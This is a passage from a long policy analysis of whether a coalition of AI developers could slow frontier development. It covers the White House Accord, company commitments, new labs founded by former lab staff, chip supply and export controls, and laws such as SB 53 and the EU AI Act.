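Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the Accord. Amodei told reporters that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start" and that Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility".

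Sacks's reaction is odd given the challenge of 12 September, because the Accord did not commit anyone to slowing down. Perhaps he never wanted a slowdown and always preferred self-policing.

The next table separates what each company said from what it has taken on since.

| Company | Position on 12 September | Taken on since | Announced limit on its own speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the plan and committed to evaluators | The Accord, a six-week training delay, a 14-day wait | Small |
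| OpenAI | Agreed with the need to pace | The Accord, a promise to admit evaluators | None |
| Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | The Accord | None |
| SpaceXAI | Called Amodei right | The Accord | None |
| Meta | Not among the endorsers | The Accord | None |

Anthropic came nearest to meeting Sacks's challenge, eleven weeks after it and with measures that buy little time.

All five companies released new models between September and November. These releases broke no promise, but they show why it is hard to hold a company to an endorsement that doesn't include a number. If Google delayed a model from September to October, it slowed the frontier by a month, but nobody outside Google could tell. Outsiders can at least check Anthropic's six-week figure against the calendar.

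Meta must put the same four layers of control in place by the same dates as Google and SpaceXAI, although they endorsed a slower pace and Meta endorsed nothing. A coalition that counted the September endorsers as members and Meta as a holdout would be classifying developers by their stated opinions rather than by what they are obliged to do.

### Safeguards without a signature

Moonshot has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU Code. Other Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, so Moonshot presumably could have too. It was not invited to join the Accord, so it isn't a holdout there. It has nevertheless adopted a safeguard that sacrifices some capability.

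Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot then published the weights, and downloaded copies keep the safeguard.

The size of the effect is less impressive. The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The model fails 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%. An attacker would therefore fail about twice as often on a first attempt, but could try again. If failures were random, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. They are probably not random, because some tasks need knowledge that the model lacks, and a second attempt helps less with those. A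 determined user could also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or train it back into the model.

A coalition against misuse needs to know whether the model is still capable enough to be dangerous. If a model that scores 81% can give serious help to an attacker, Moonshot's safeguard slows some attackers but does little to strengthen the weakest link. A removal that brought the score back to 33% would have done more. Moonshot is restrained, but less than a coalition would need.

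#### Signatories that fell short

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft at the summit, but it covered only models that the company was not yet developing. It also did not explain how xAI would choose its safeguards, an explanation the Seoul text requires. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months.

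That deadline passed in May. xAI released Grok 4 in July, still without a finished framework, and published the framework in August, six months after the summit. xAI faced no penalty because the commitments don't include any.

METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published frameworks in 2025, and Zhipu was not one of them. A year later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which refused none of the risky tasks in SaferAI's tests. Zhipu has promised far more than Moonshot, since it signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, but Moonshot showed more restraint in practice by giving up part of a dangerous skill.

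The comparison is imperfect. SaferAI measured whether a model refuses, while Moonshot's figures measure whether it succeeds, so Kimi K3.1 Pro might also refuse nothing. Zhipu may have taken precautions that a refusal test doesn't detect. Still, the records of xAI and Zhipu make it hard to treat a signature as evidence that a safeguard exists.

Some compliance disputes can't be settled because the promises are too vague. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing its safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments call for companies to report publicly on what their models can do but set no deadline, so both sides could cite the text in their favor.

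#### What a signature is still good for

xAI had promised a document by a set date, so people noticed when it was late. Critics could ask for that specific document, and the company eventually produced it. Moonshot had never said it would write a framework, so nobody could have accused it of being late with one.

A signed commitment is also better evidence of how a developer will handle its next model than how it handled its last one. Moonshot may have removed the cyberattack material out of real concern, or to reassure foreign customers and regulators. It has not promised to do so again, and a change in the market could eliminate the second motive.

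A coalition against misuse would want Moonshot to cut the dangerous skill further, until the model scores below an agreed threshold on a test that Moonshot doesn't run itself. It would also want Moonshot to commit in writing to meeting that threshold before it publishes any weights. Moonshot could currently put the cyberattack material back into its next model without breaking any commitment. If it didn't announce the change, its competitors would learn of it only when somebody tested the published weights.

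## New developers founded by former lab staff

If every leading AI developer had joined a coalition at the end of 2020, it would now be missing Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and whose Claude Fable 5.2 leads the public rankings. It would also be missing xAI (now SpaceXAI), Moonshot and DeepSeek, all founded in 2023. A coalition of today's leaders could become incomplete in the same way, because many of the people best able to start a new developer work for its members.

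### Who has reached the frontier

The table covers the best-known companies that former staff of leading AI labs have started or helped to start since 2021.

| Company | Founded | Where the founders came from | Money raised | First model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | About $30 billion by March 2026 | Claude 3 Opus, after about three years |
| xAI | March 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | Grok 3, after about two years |
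| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI, Apple | About $8 billion | None released |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | OpenAI | At least $2 billion | None |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Meta | At least $1.03 billion | None |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Google | $1.2 billion | None |

Anthropic's total comes from the data vendor ALTSS and is already out of date. Only Anthropic and xAI have reached or come close to the frontier.

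Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to judge because it has released nothing. Globes thought in August that a launch might be close, but it did not happen, even though investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives the company an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026. FutureSearch expects a frontier-class model around April 2031, nearly seven years after the company's founding, but still considers Safe Superintelligence the most credible challenger among the new labs.

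Thinking Machines released its first full model, Inkling, in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave it 41 points on the Intelligence Index, three more than the previous best American open-weight model. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company as saying that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is concentrating on models that customers can adapt but is already training more powerful ones.

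Several newer companies aim to develop frontier AI. Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers founded Discovery Loop to automate research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the company plans to have AI agents run thousands of experiments at once, beginning with its own machine-learning work. Supporters of pacing most want to slow this kind of research. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Ineffable Intelligence, a $5 billion startup, wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for game-playing AI. Recursive Superintelligence, whose co-founder Tim Rocktäschel was a principal scientist at DeepMind, is working on AI that improves itself and has reportedly raised $500 million, according to Daily AI Bites' *The $18.8 Billion AI Brain Drain*, which is not a strong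 source.

Other former lab staff choose narrower work. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) describes a drug-discovery company that was in talks to raise $200 million before it had a name. A coalition trying to slow frontier AI development does not need a company like that to join.

Most entrants that aim for the frontier will probably fail. Of the ten best-funded generative AI startups at the beginning of 2024, three have since gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a buyer or become hollow shells, according to S&P Global (2026). But a coalition has to worry about the most successful entrant. If twenty well-funded entrants each had an independent 5% chance of reaching the frontier, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

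### What leavers take with them

A new developer needs know-how, staff, money and computing power. Researchers who leave a leading lab bring know-how and can usually attract staff and money, but they have to buy computing power.

Departing staff are not allowed to take model weights, code or data, but they remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. Losing their old employer's tools may not set them back much. Discovery Loop says it built its own version-control system and cluster scheduler (software that divides computing jobs among machines) within days of launching. Former staff's knowledge normally goes out of date as their old colleagues make progress, but if the old employer pauses, that knowledge stays current for as long as the pause lasts.

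New labs start with few people. Safe Superintelligence has about 50 and Discovery Loop 43, while Anthropic had more than 5,500 in July. Thinking Machines had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from competitors by the time it launched. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, which does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join or start a competitor. A coalition member based there can do little to stop its staff from doing either.

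Investors fund new labs on the strength of their founders' reputations. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, and Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion within four. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the neolab* counts more than 40 new labs that raised a combined $40 billion in three years. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026), a rough compilation of public data, puts the total at $74 billion, so the figure depends heavily on which companies are included. Radical co-led Discovery Loop's funding round and has an interest in making the boom look solid. Even so, a lack of money does not seem to be what keeps new labs from the frontier.

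Access to computing power might limit new developers. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Safe Superintelligence will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, the second-highest figure among the six new labs it compared. By comparison, OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Safe Superintelligence's figure is high for a new lab mainly because of its deal with Nvidia, so a chipmaker's decision can matter more to an entrant than another billion dollars from investors.

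An entrant can save some of that computing power by starting from another company's model. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of training Inkling. A company founded on the first day of a pause could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is two to six months behind the frontier, and hire people who know how to improve it. It might then reach the frontier in much less than the two years xAI took. None of the companies in the table has reached the frontier this way yet, so this is only a possibility.

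### The threat of entry

Around 1980, the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed a theory of markets in which few firms compete but many could. A market is *contestable* if a new firm can enter at no disadvantage, win customers before the existing firms respond, and leave without losing its investment. Even a monopolist in such a market can't charge much more than its costs, because a higher price would attract a competitor that takes the profit and leaves. The standard example was an airline route, since an airline can fly its planes elsewhere if the route becomes unprofitable. Later studies found that airlines already flying a route affected fares more than those that could enter it, so the threat of entry is weaker than the pure theory implies.

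The threat of entry is usually good for customers but bad for a coalition. Developers that hold back capability, like a cartel that raises its price, leave customers for an entrant to serve. If AI were perfectly contestable, restraint could not last even if every existing developer joined the coalition.

How contestable AI is depends partly on how much a failed entrant loses. It can't recover what it spent on training once its model is out of date, but it can resell its chips, and a larger company may pay well for its staff. Radical Ventures says investors increasingly see elite researchers as an asset that protects them if the company fails. Suppose investors put $5 billion into an entrant that would be worth $100 billion if it reached the frontier. To break even, they need a 5% chance of success if they would lose everything in a failure, but only about 3% if they could recover $2 billion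 by selling the team.

Existing developers can also respond quickly, which makes the market less contestable. A paused coalition still has its staff and data centres. It could announce that it will resume as soon as an outsider comes within, say, two months of the frontier, and investors who believed this would expect much less than $100 billion. But an entrant that came anyway would end the pause for everybody.

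#### A target that stands still

Restraint makes entry more attractive because it lets slower entrants catch up. On the scale used earlier, suppose the frontier is at 100 and gains 10 points a month, while an entrant starts at 0 and gains 8. At those rates the entrant never catches up, so a sensible investor would stay away. If the leaders slow to 5 points a month, the entrant catches up in 33 months, and if they stop, it catches up in 12.5.

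The cost of entry also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, if a frontier training run cost $100 million in 2023, its equivalent in 2026 costs about $1.4 billion, more than Discovery Loop has raised in total. This rising cost is the best reason to think that today's leaders will have few new competitors, but it applies only while the frontier keeps moving. Epoch AI also estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the frontier stood still for two years, matching it would cost about an eighth as much, or $170 million. The saving would be smaller if the pause also slowed research on algorithms, much of which happens at the paused companies.

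New companies matter more the longer a coalition wants to hold back. A new company could hardly form, raise money and reach the frontier during a pause of two or three months, and existing developers such as Meta would end the pause much sooner than a new company could. Amodei's extra year or two is about as long as xAI needed to reach the frontier, and companies like Safe Superintelligence have a head start. A delay until 2040, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would leave time for several generations of new companies.

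### Whether people would leave to go faster

Besides lowering costs, a pause could lead staff and investors who want to go faster to leave a paused company and start another. This would break the coalition only if they cared enough about speed to leave, raised the money, got the chips, and reached the frontier before the pause ended.

The clearest evidence that staff might want speed is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. In Platformer's view, they preferred to work at an ordinary startup, and their equity would be worth millions of dollars if the company did well commercially. A pause would threaten that equity. But employees with valuable shares would also have something to lose by leaving, so the equity might keep them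 at the company during a pause if they expect work to resume.

None of the companies in the table began because a lab had slowed down too much. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted more caution. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after failing to remove Altman, and chose the name to reflect its purpose, according to Hetzner (2024). Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported that LeCun left Meta after clashing with its leaders over the direction of research. But no leading lab had slowed down when these companies began, so nobody had that reason to leave. Anthropic's six-week delay is the first small test of whether slowing down leads staff to found competitors, and it is too recent to have produced a startup.

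There is more evidence about what researchers could do after leaving a lab than about whether a pause would cause them to leave. Investors have funded famous researchers within months, without asking for a product. Chips are harder to get, though Nvidia has been willing to supply some of these companies. Anthropic and xAI took two to three years to reach the frontier, when competing cost less than it does today. A pause of several years could therefore plausibly lead staff to leave and found a company that reaches the frontier before the pause ends.

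#### Cautious founders

A new company can hinder a coalition even if its founder is cautious. Fortune (2025) quoted Safe Superintelligence's plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Anthropic set out to be more careful than OpenAI and became the developer that the others have to catch. It may have improved safety, but its existence means that one more company must agree to a slowdown.

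However, cautious founders may be easier to recruit. Anthropic proposed the September plan, and the heads of research at the two best-known newer labs have signed a statement in favour of being able to slow down. If a new developer joins as soon as it enters the field, the coalition's only added burden is negotiating with one more member.

#### Entrants that disappear into larger companies

Larger companies often absorb new developers at an early stage. David Luan, a former engineering head at OpenAI, co-founded Adept, which raised $350 million in 2023. Amazon then hired the founders, and Luan later ran its AI agents lab, according to *The OpenAI mafia*. Meta tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. Two of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

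If a coalition member hires the staff of a failed entrant, they come back under the agreement, but if a holdout hires them, it gains a team that was trying to reach the frontier. Members could try to keep the field small by buying every promising entrant, but competition authorities would probably object. These purchases would also make founding a lab more profitable, since investors could count on a buyer, so the coalition would face more entrants.

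### What employees asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by many of the companies' employees, was published on 28 July, two months before the company heads endorsed a slower pace. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argues that capability could soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it commits neither the signatories nor their employers to anything.

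An early version of the *Pacing the Frontier* website listed 1,171 signatories, and by September there were 1,386. In a copy of the list, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which leaves 18 from all other companies combined. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, found SpaceXAI conspicuously missing. He also cited a count in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff.

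The statement's signatories included some of the labs' own leaders, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories' published comments showed they did not all agree.

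Few people at the new labs signed the statement, but those who did were prominent. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Developers in the all-or-nothing game lack this kind of common knowledge. Schulman would also like labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

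By September, Sutskever was among the leading names on *Pacing the Frontier*. He accepted that the problem was real but wrote that the approach "works only if it is done internationally", and that a bad implementation could make things worse. His condition would rule out a pact among American companies alone, including one that his own company might otherwise join. The condition is reasonable for a long pause but stricter than necessary for one shorter than the American lead over China.

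Both were speaking for themselves, and neither of their companies has made a matching commitment. But both want the field to be able to slow down, and they run research at the kind of company whose absence could leave a coalition of today's leading developers incomplete.

### Refusing to work for outsiders

Staff could go further than signing statements and refuse to work for a developer that stays outside a coalition. A threat to leave worked at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman returned and most of the board left. But nearly all the employees took part, they wanted the same simple thing, and getting it protected their own wealth. A boycott for the sake of restraint would lack these advantages.

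A boycott by ordinary employees would do little to stop a new lab, which needs few people. If all 546 Anthropic signatories in Mowshowitz's count refused to join one, about 5,000 of their colleagues would still be available, and Discovery Loop has a staff of 43. Many of those colleagues aren't researchers, but a new lab could also recruit from OpenAI, Google, Meta and universities. Well-known researchers have more influence. Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion because of who was starting it, so a promise by a few dozen such people not to found, join or advise a lab outside the coalition could hinder a new lab more than a thousand refusals by ordinary employees would. Nobody has made such a promise. Employers couldn't easily arrange one, because American authorities treat agreements between companies not to hire one another's staff as illegal.

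When a developer refuses to join, the staff who matter are its current employees. A large developer can replace a few who resign, but not most of its researchers at once. The July statement suggests that support is weakest at the developers where a coalition would need it most, with 62 signatures from Meta on the first day and hardly any from SpaceXAI. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names. People who won't sign publicly are unlikely to resign publicly, and a threat to resign can't put pressure on a company that doesn't know who is making it.

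Google's record suggests that employers have become harder for staff to influence. In 2018, Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, after staff protested. When employees objected to another Pentagon contract in 2026, Google defended the work, according to The Information's *Google Defends Military Work After Employee Backlash to Pentagon Contract*. Employees may soon have even less influence, because a company that has automated AI research can lose many of its researchers and keep operating. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they are close to automating this research.

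## Making restraint reach developers that have not joined

A new lab doesn't need most of a coalition's employees, but it does need chips, and eventually customers and a government that lets it operate. A coalition that can't recruit an outsider could try to restrain it through any of these. The members the coalition most needs may therefore be companies that don't train frontier models.

### Who controls computing power

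Few companies supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones outside China, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent them out.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, with one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit.

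| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents nearly all of it |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents nearly all of it |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent company |

The estimates are rough (Google's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million) and a year old. The five developers together used about 6.1 million, which Epoch AI says is probably under half of the world's total. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

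A cloud company that refused to rent out its chips would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most, but both already say they want a slower pace. Any slowdown much longer than two months needs Meta to take part, and Meta mostly uses chips it owns. Refusing to rent out chips would therefore put the least pressure on Meta, the developer that most needs it.

Refusing to rent out computing power works better on entrants, which usually rent it. But even if all five big owners turned an entrant away, the remaining 29% of the world's computing power would be two to three times what OpenAI uses. Some of it belongs to companies that would welcome the business. SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Cloud companies would face the same free-rider problem as developers, because any that kept renting out capacity would gain the customers the others refused.

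Chipmakers could restrain Meta by refusing to sell it chips. But Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, so refusing one of them would cost it roughly a tenth of that revenue. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but the Accord doesn't restrict whom it sells to. A refusal by Nvidia would also have little effect on Google. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* shows that Google gets about three-quarters of its computing power from chips it designs itself. TSMC makes both kinds of chip and could cut off both companies, but it has no obvious reason to unless a government orders it.

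#### How fast a chip cutoff works

A developer that can't buy new chips keeps the ones it has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that quarterly additions of computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total computing power grows at the same rate, a developer with a fixed stock will see its share of the total fall to 40% of its starting level after a year.

Research slows less than that. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the chips gives 1.9 times the research speed implies that speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power. Suppose an outsider needs the usual growth in chips to keep its usual pace. After t years without new chips, it works at

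1 / √(2.5^t)

of that pace, or 63% after one year. If a coalition stops and its suppliers cut the outsider off on the same day, a six-month lead lasts about seven months. A 12-month lead lasts about 16 months, and an 18-month lead about two and a half years. Cutting off new chips is therefore nearly useless to a coalition with a short lead and valuable to one with a long lead.

### Export controls and smuggling

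A government can limit developers that have not joined by forbidding chipmakers to sell to them. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them. They therefore affect Chinese developers, which an American coalition can't recruit or sue.

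Governments can also relax such rules for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip that the controls had blocked, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Buyers can get around the controls mainly by obtaining chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or by using chips in another country over the internet. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that American lawmakers worry about both.

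Nvidia denied for years that anyone was smuggling its best chips into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had never publicly admitted this before.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

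Sales ended at least five months, and possibly as many as 18, after Huang learned of the investigation. American developers lead Chinese ones by about two to six months. Enforcement that slow could fail throughout a short pause before anyone acted.

Huang writes in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has built software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it, and has created a chief compliance officer role and a board committee on export controls. Huang also believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That is a weak assurance, because a seller has little reason to look hard for smugglers when finding one means losing a sale. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat,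 asking why the government had let the smuggling happen.

Leaky controls can still have a large effect. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If uncounted smuggling raised China's total by half, the ratio would still be about five to one.

#### The bills before Congress

Mowshowitz lists the three bills Amodei supports that would tighten the controls. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

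The Chip Security Act deals most directly with the problem Huang described, since Nvidia would no longer have to rely on a customer's word about where its chips are. But a Chinese developer could still train remotely on a chip in Malaysia whose owner reports its location accurately. Amodei wants to block that remote access too.

Supporters hope to pass chip measures as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On the day of Huang's testimony, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that Scott, a Republican committee chairman, had backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Tiahrt (2026) had argued in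 *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving such measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Congress had not passed the final bill by 5 December.

Export controls lengthen the coalition's lead, so its members can slow down for longer before other developers catch up. They do much less against misuse, because running a published model takes far fewer chips than training one, and an attacker who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it anywhere.

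### Access to leading models

Developers use AI models in their own research, so a developer that refuses to serve a rival denies it a research tool as well as answers it could distil into its own models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese groups, wherever those companies were based.

A rival that developers refuse to serve can open accounts under false names or buy through a reseller. It can also go to another developer, so a refusal works only if everyone with a comparable model joins in. Denying access therefore can't make up for a developer that hasn't joined. If Anthropic and OpenAI refused to serve an entrant while Google kept serving it, the entrant would lose very little.

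Open-weight models further limit how much a developer loses when it is refused access to closed models. Anyone can use the best open model, which is perhaps two to six months behind the best closed one, so a refusal sets a developer back by at most that gap. Meta and Google would lose less because they have strong models of their own.

### Access to markets

A country can also refuse to buy from developers that don't meet its terms. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed such a rule for Chinese open-weight models. In their report, they say American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs propose barring the models from federal contract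 work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

The proposal has a security purpose, and the chairs may well be right that removing the models later would take years. But it has several weaknesses as a way to restrain Chinese developers.

Moonshot gives its weights away, so it earns nothing when an American contractor downloads them. If such contractors were barred from using them, Moonshot would lose some paying customers, some influence and perhaps some investors. The Montreal Protocol had a more direct effect on makers of refrigerators that contained CFCs, who lost sales when its members stopped trading with outsiders.

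The rule would also treat all Chinese models alike. Moonshot, which removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, would face the same ban as a company that had removed none. The Montreal Protocol let members trade with outsiders that complied with its terms. If the ban similarly exempted companies that met a safety standard, Moonshot would have a reason to meet it.

A purchasing rule doesn't affect attackers, because they don't bid for federal contracts. The plan to build up American open models could even make misuse worse, because it would add publishers whose models nobody can recall.

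Contractors could evade the ban by using a Chinese model under another name, or an American model trained on data from a Chinese one. Thinking Machines, for example, trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Officials would have to decide whether the ban covers such models.

### Laws that bind every developer

A law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, including companies that would never sign an agreement. To determine which developers have the strictest duties, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use the amount of computation that went into training a model.

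| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Adjustment to the threshold | Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The Commission can add models below the threshold |
| Event that triggers the duties | Training a model above the threshold | Putting the model on the EU market |
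| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's, and its rules apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, including Chinese publishers of open weights. SB 53 better covers models that a company keeps to itself, because it also requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. But its largest fine is only $1 million. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or about $1 million every 11 minutes.

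Safe Superintelligence shows how both laws can leave a developer largely uncovered. It has no product on the European market, and without $500 million in revenue it would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties even if it trained the world's most capable model.

An efficient developer can also stay below a computing threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by this estimate its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. If better algorithms keep halving the computation needed for a given capability every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Lawmakers can lower the thresholds, but the rules will then cover more companies that are far from the frontier.

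Neither law slows anyone down directly. They are mainly useful as a base for stronger rules.

#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a federal law because, as he argues, the public is at risk if even one company defects. His proposal has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
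2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. A further rule moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

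The first three would do the most to reduce accidents and misuse. They would also extend the voluntary practices of a few American developers to all of them. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The last two would slow frontier development, though the fifth includes little detail on how.

Blocking a model requires someone to judge whether its risk is acceptable. Lifland expects these decisions to be disputed because risk assessment is immature, but still prefers them to letting companies judge their own models. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary decisions. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law.

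Such a law may not pass soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. But Leicht thinks both Congress and the executive could soon be willing to constrain AI, whether or not China agrees to do the same.

#### Three kinds of pacing

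Leicht distinguishes three ways for a government to slow AI. *Input limits* reduce the resources that go into improving models. *Safety gates* stop development until a company meets a standard. *Speed limits* cap progress over a given period. Amodei's proposed power to block models is a safety gate, and his last two principles are speed limits. Leicht would use all three in sequence.

Different kinds of restraint have to cover different developers. A safety gate has to cover any developer whose next model could be dangerous. A speed limit has to cover the leading developers and everyone who could overtake them. An input limit has to cover anyone with enough chips, which may include companies that look small today.

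Leicht thinks input limits are popular because officials can measure them and companies find them easy to accept. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers. Meta was the most important company missing from the September endorsements, so a coalition has good reason to start with the form of restraint that Meta has said it might accept. Leicht says cynics would expect this suggestion from a company better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs. He also warns that input limits are easy to game.

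#### Capping computing power for research

The AI Futures Project prefers an input limit, such as the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean proposed. They illustrate a milder cut with a company that lowers the share of its computing power used for making models more capable from 66% to 20% and raises the share used for serving customers from 19% to 51%.

The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research, including a waiting period, needs records like these. Without them, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

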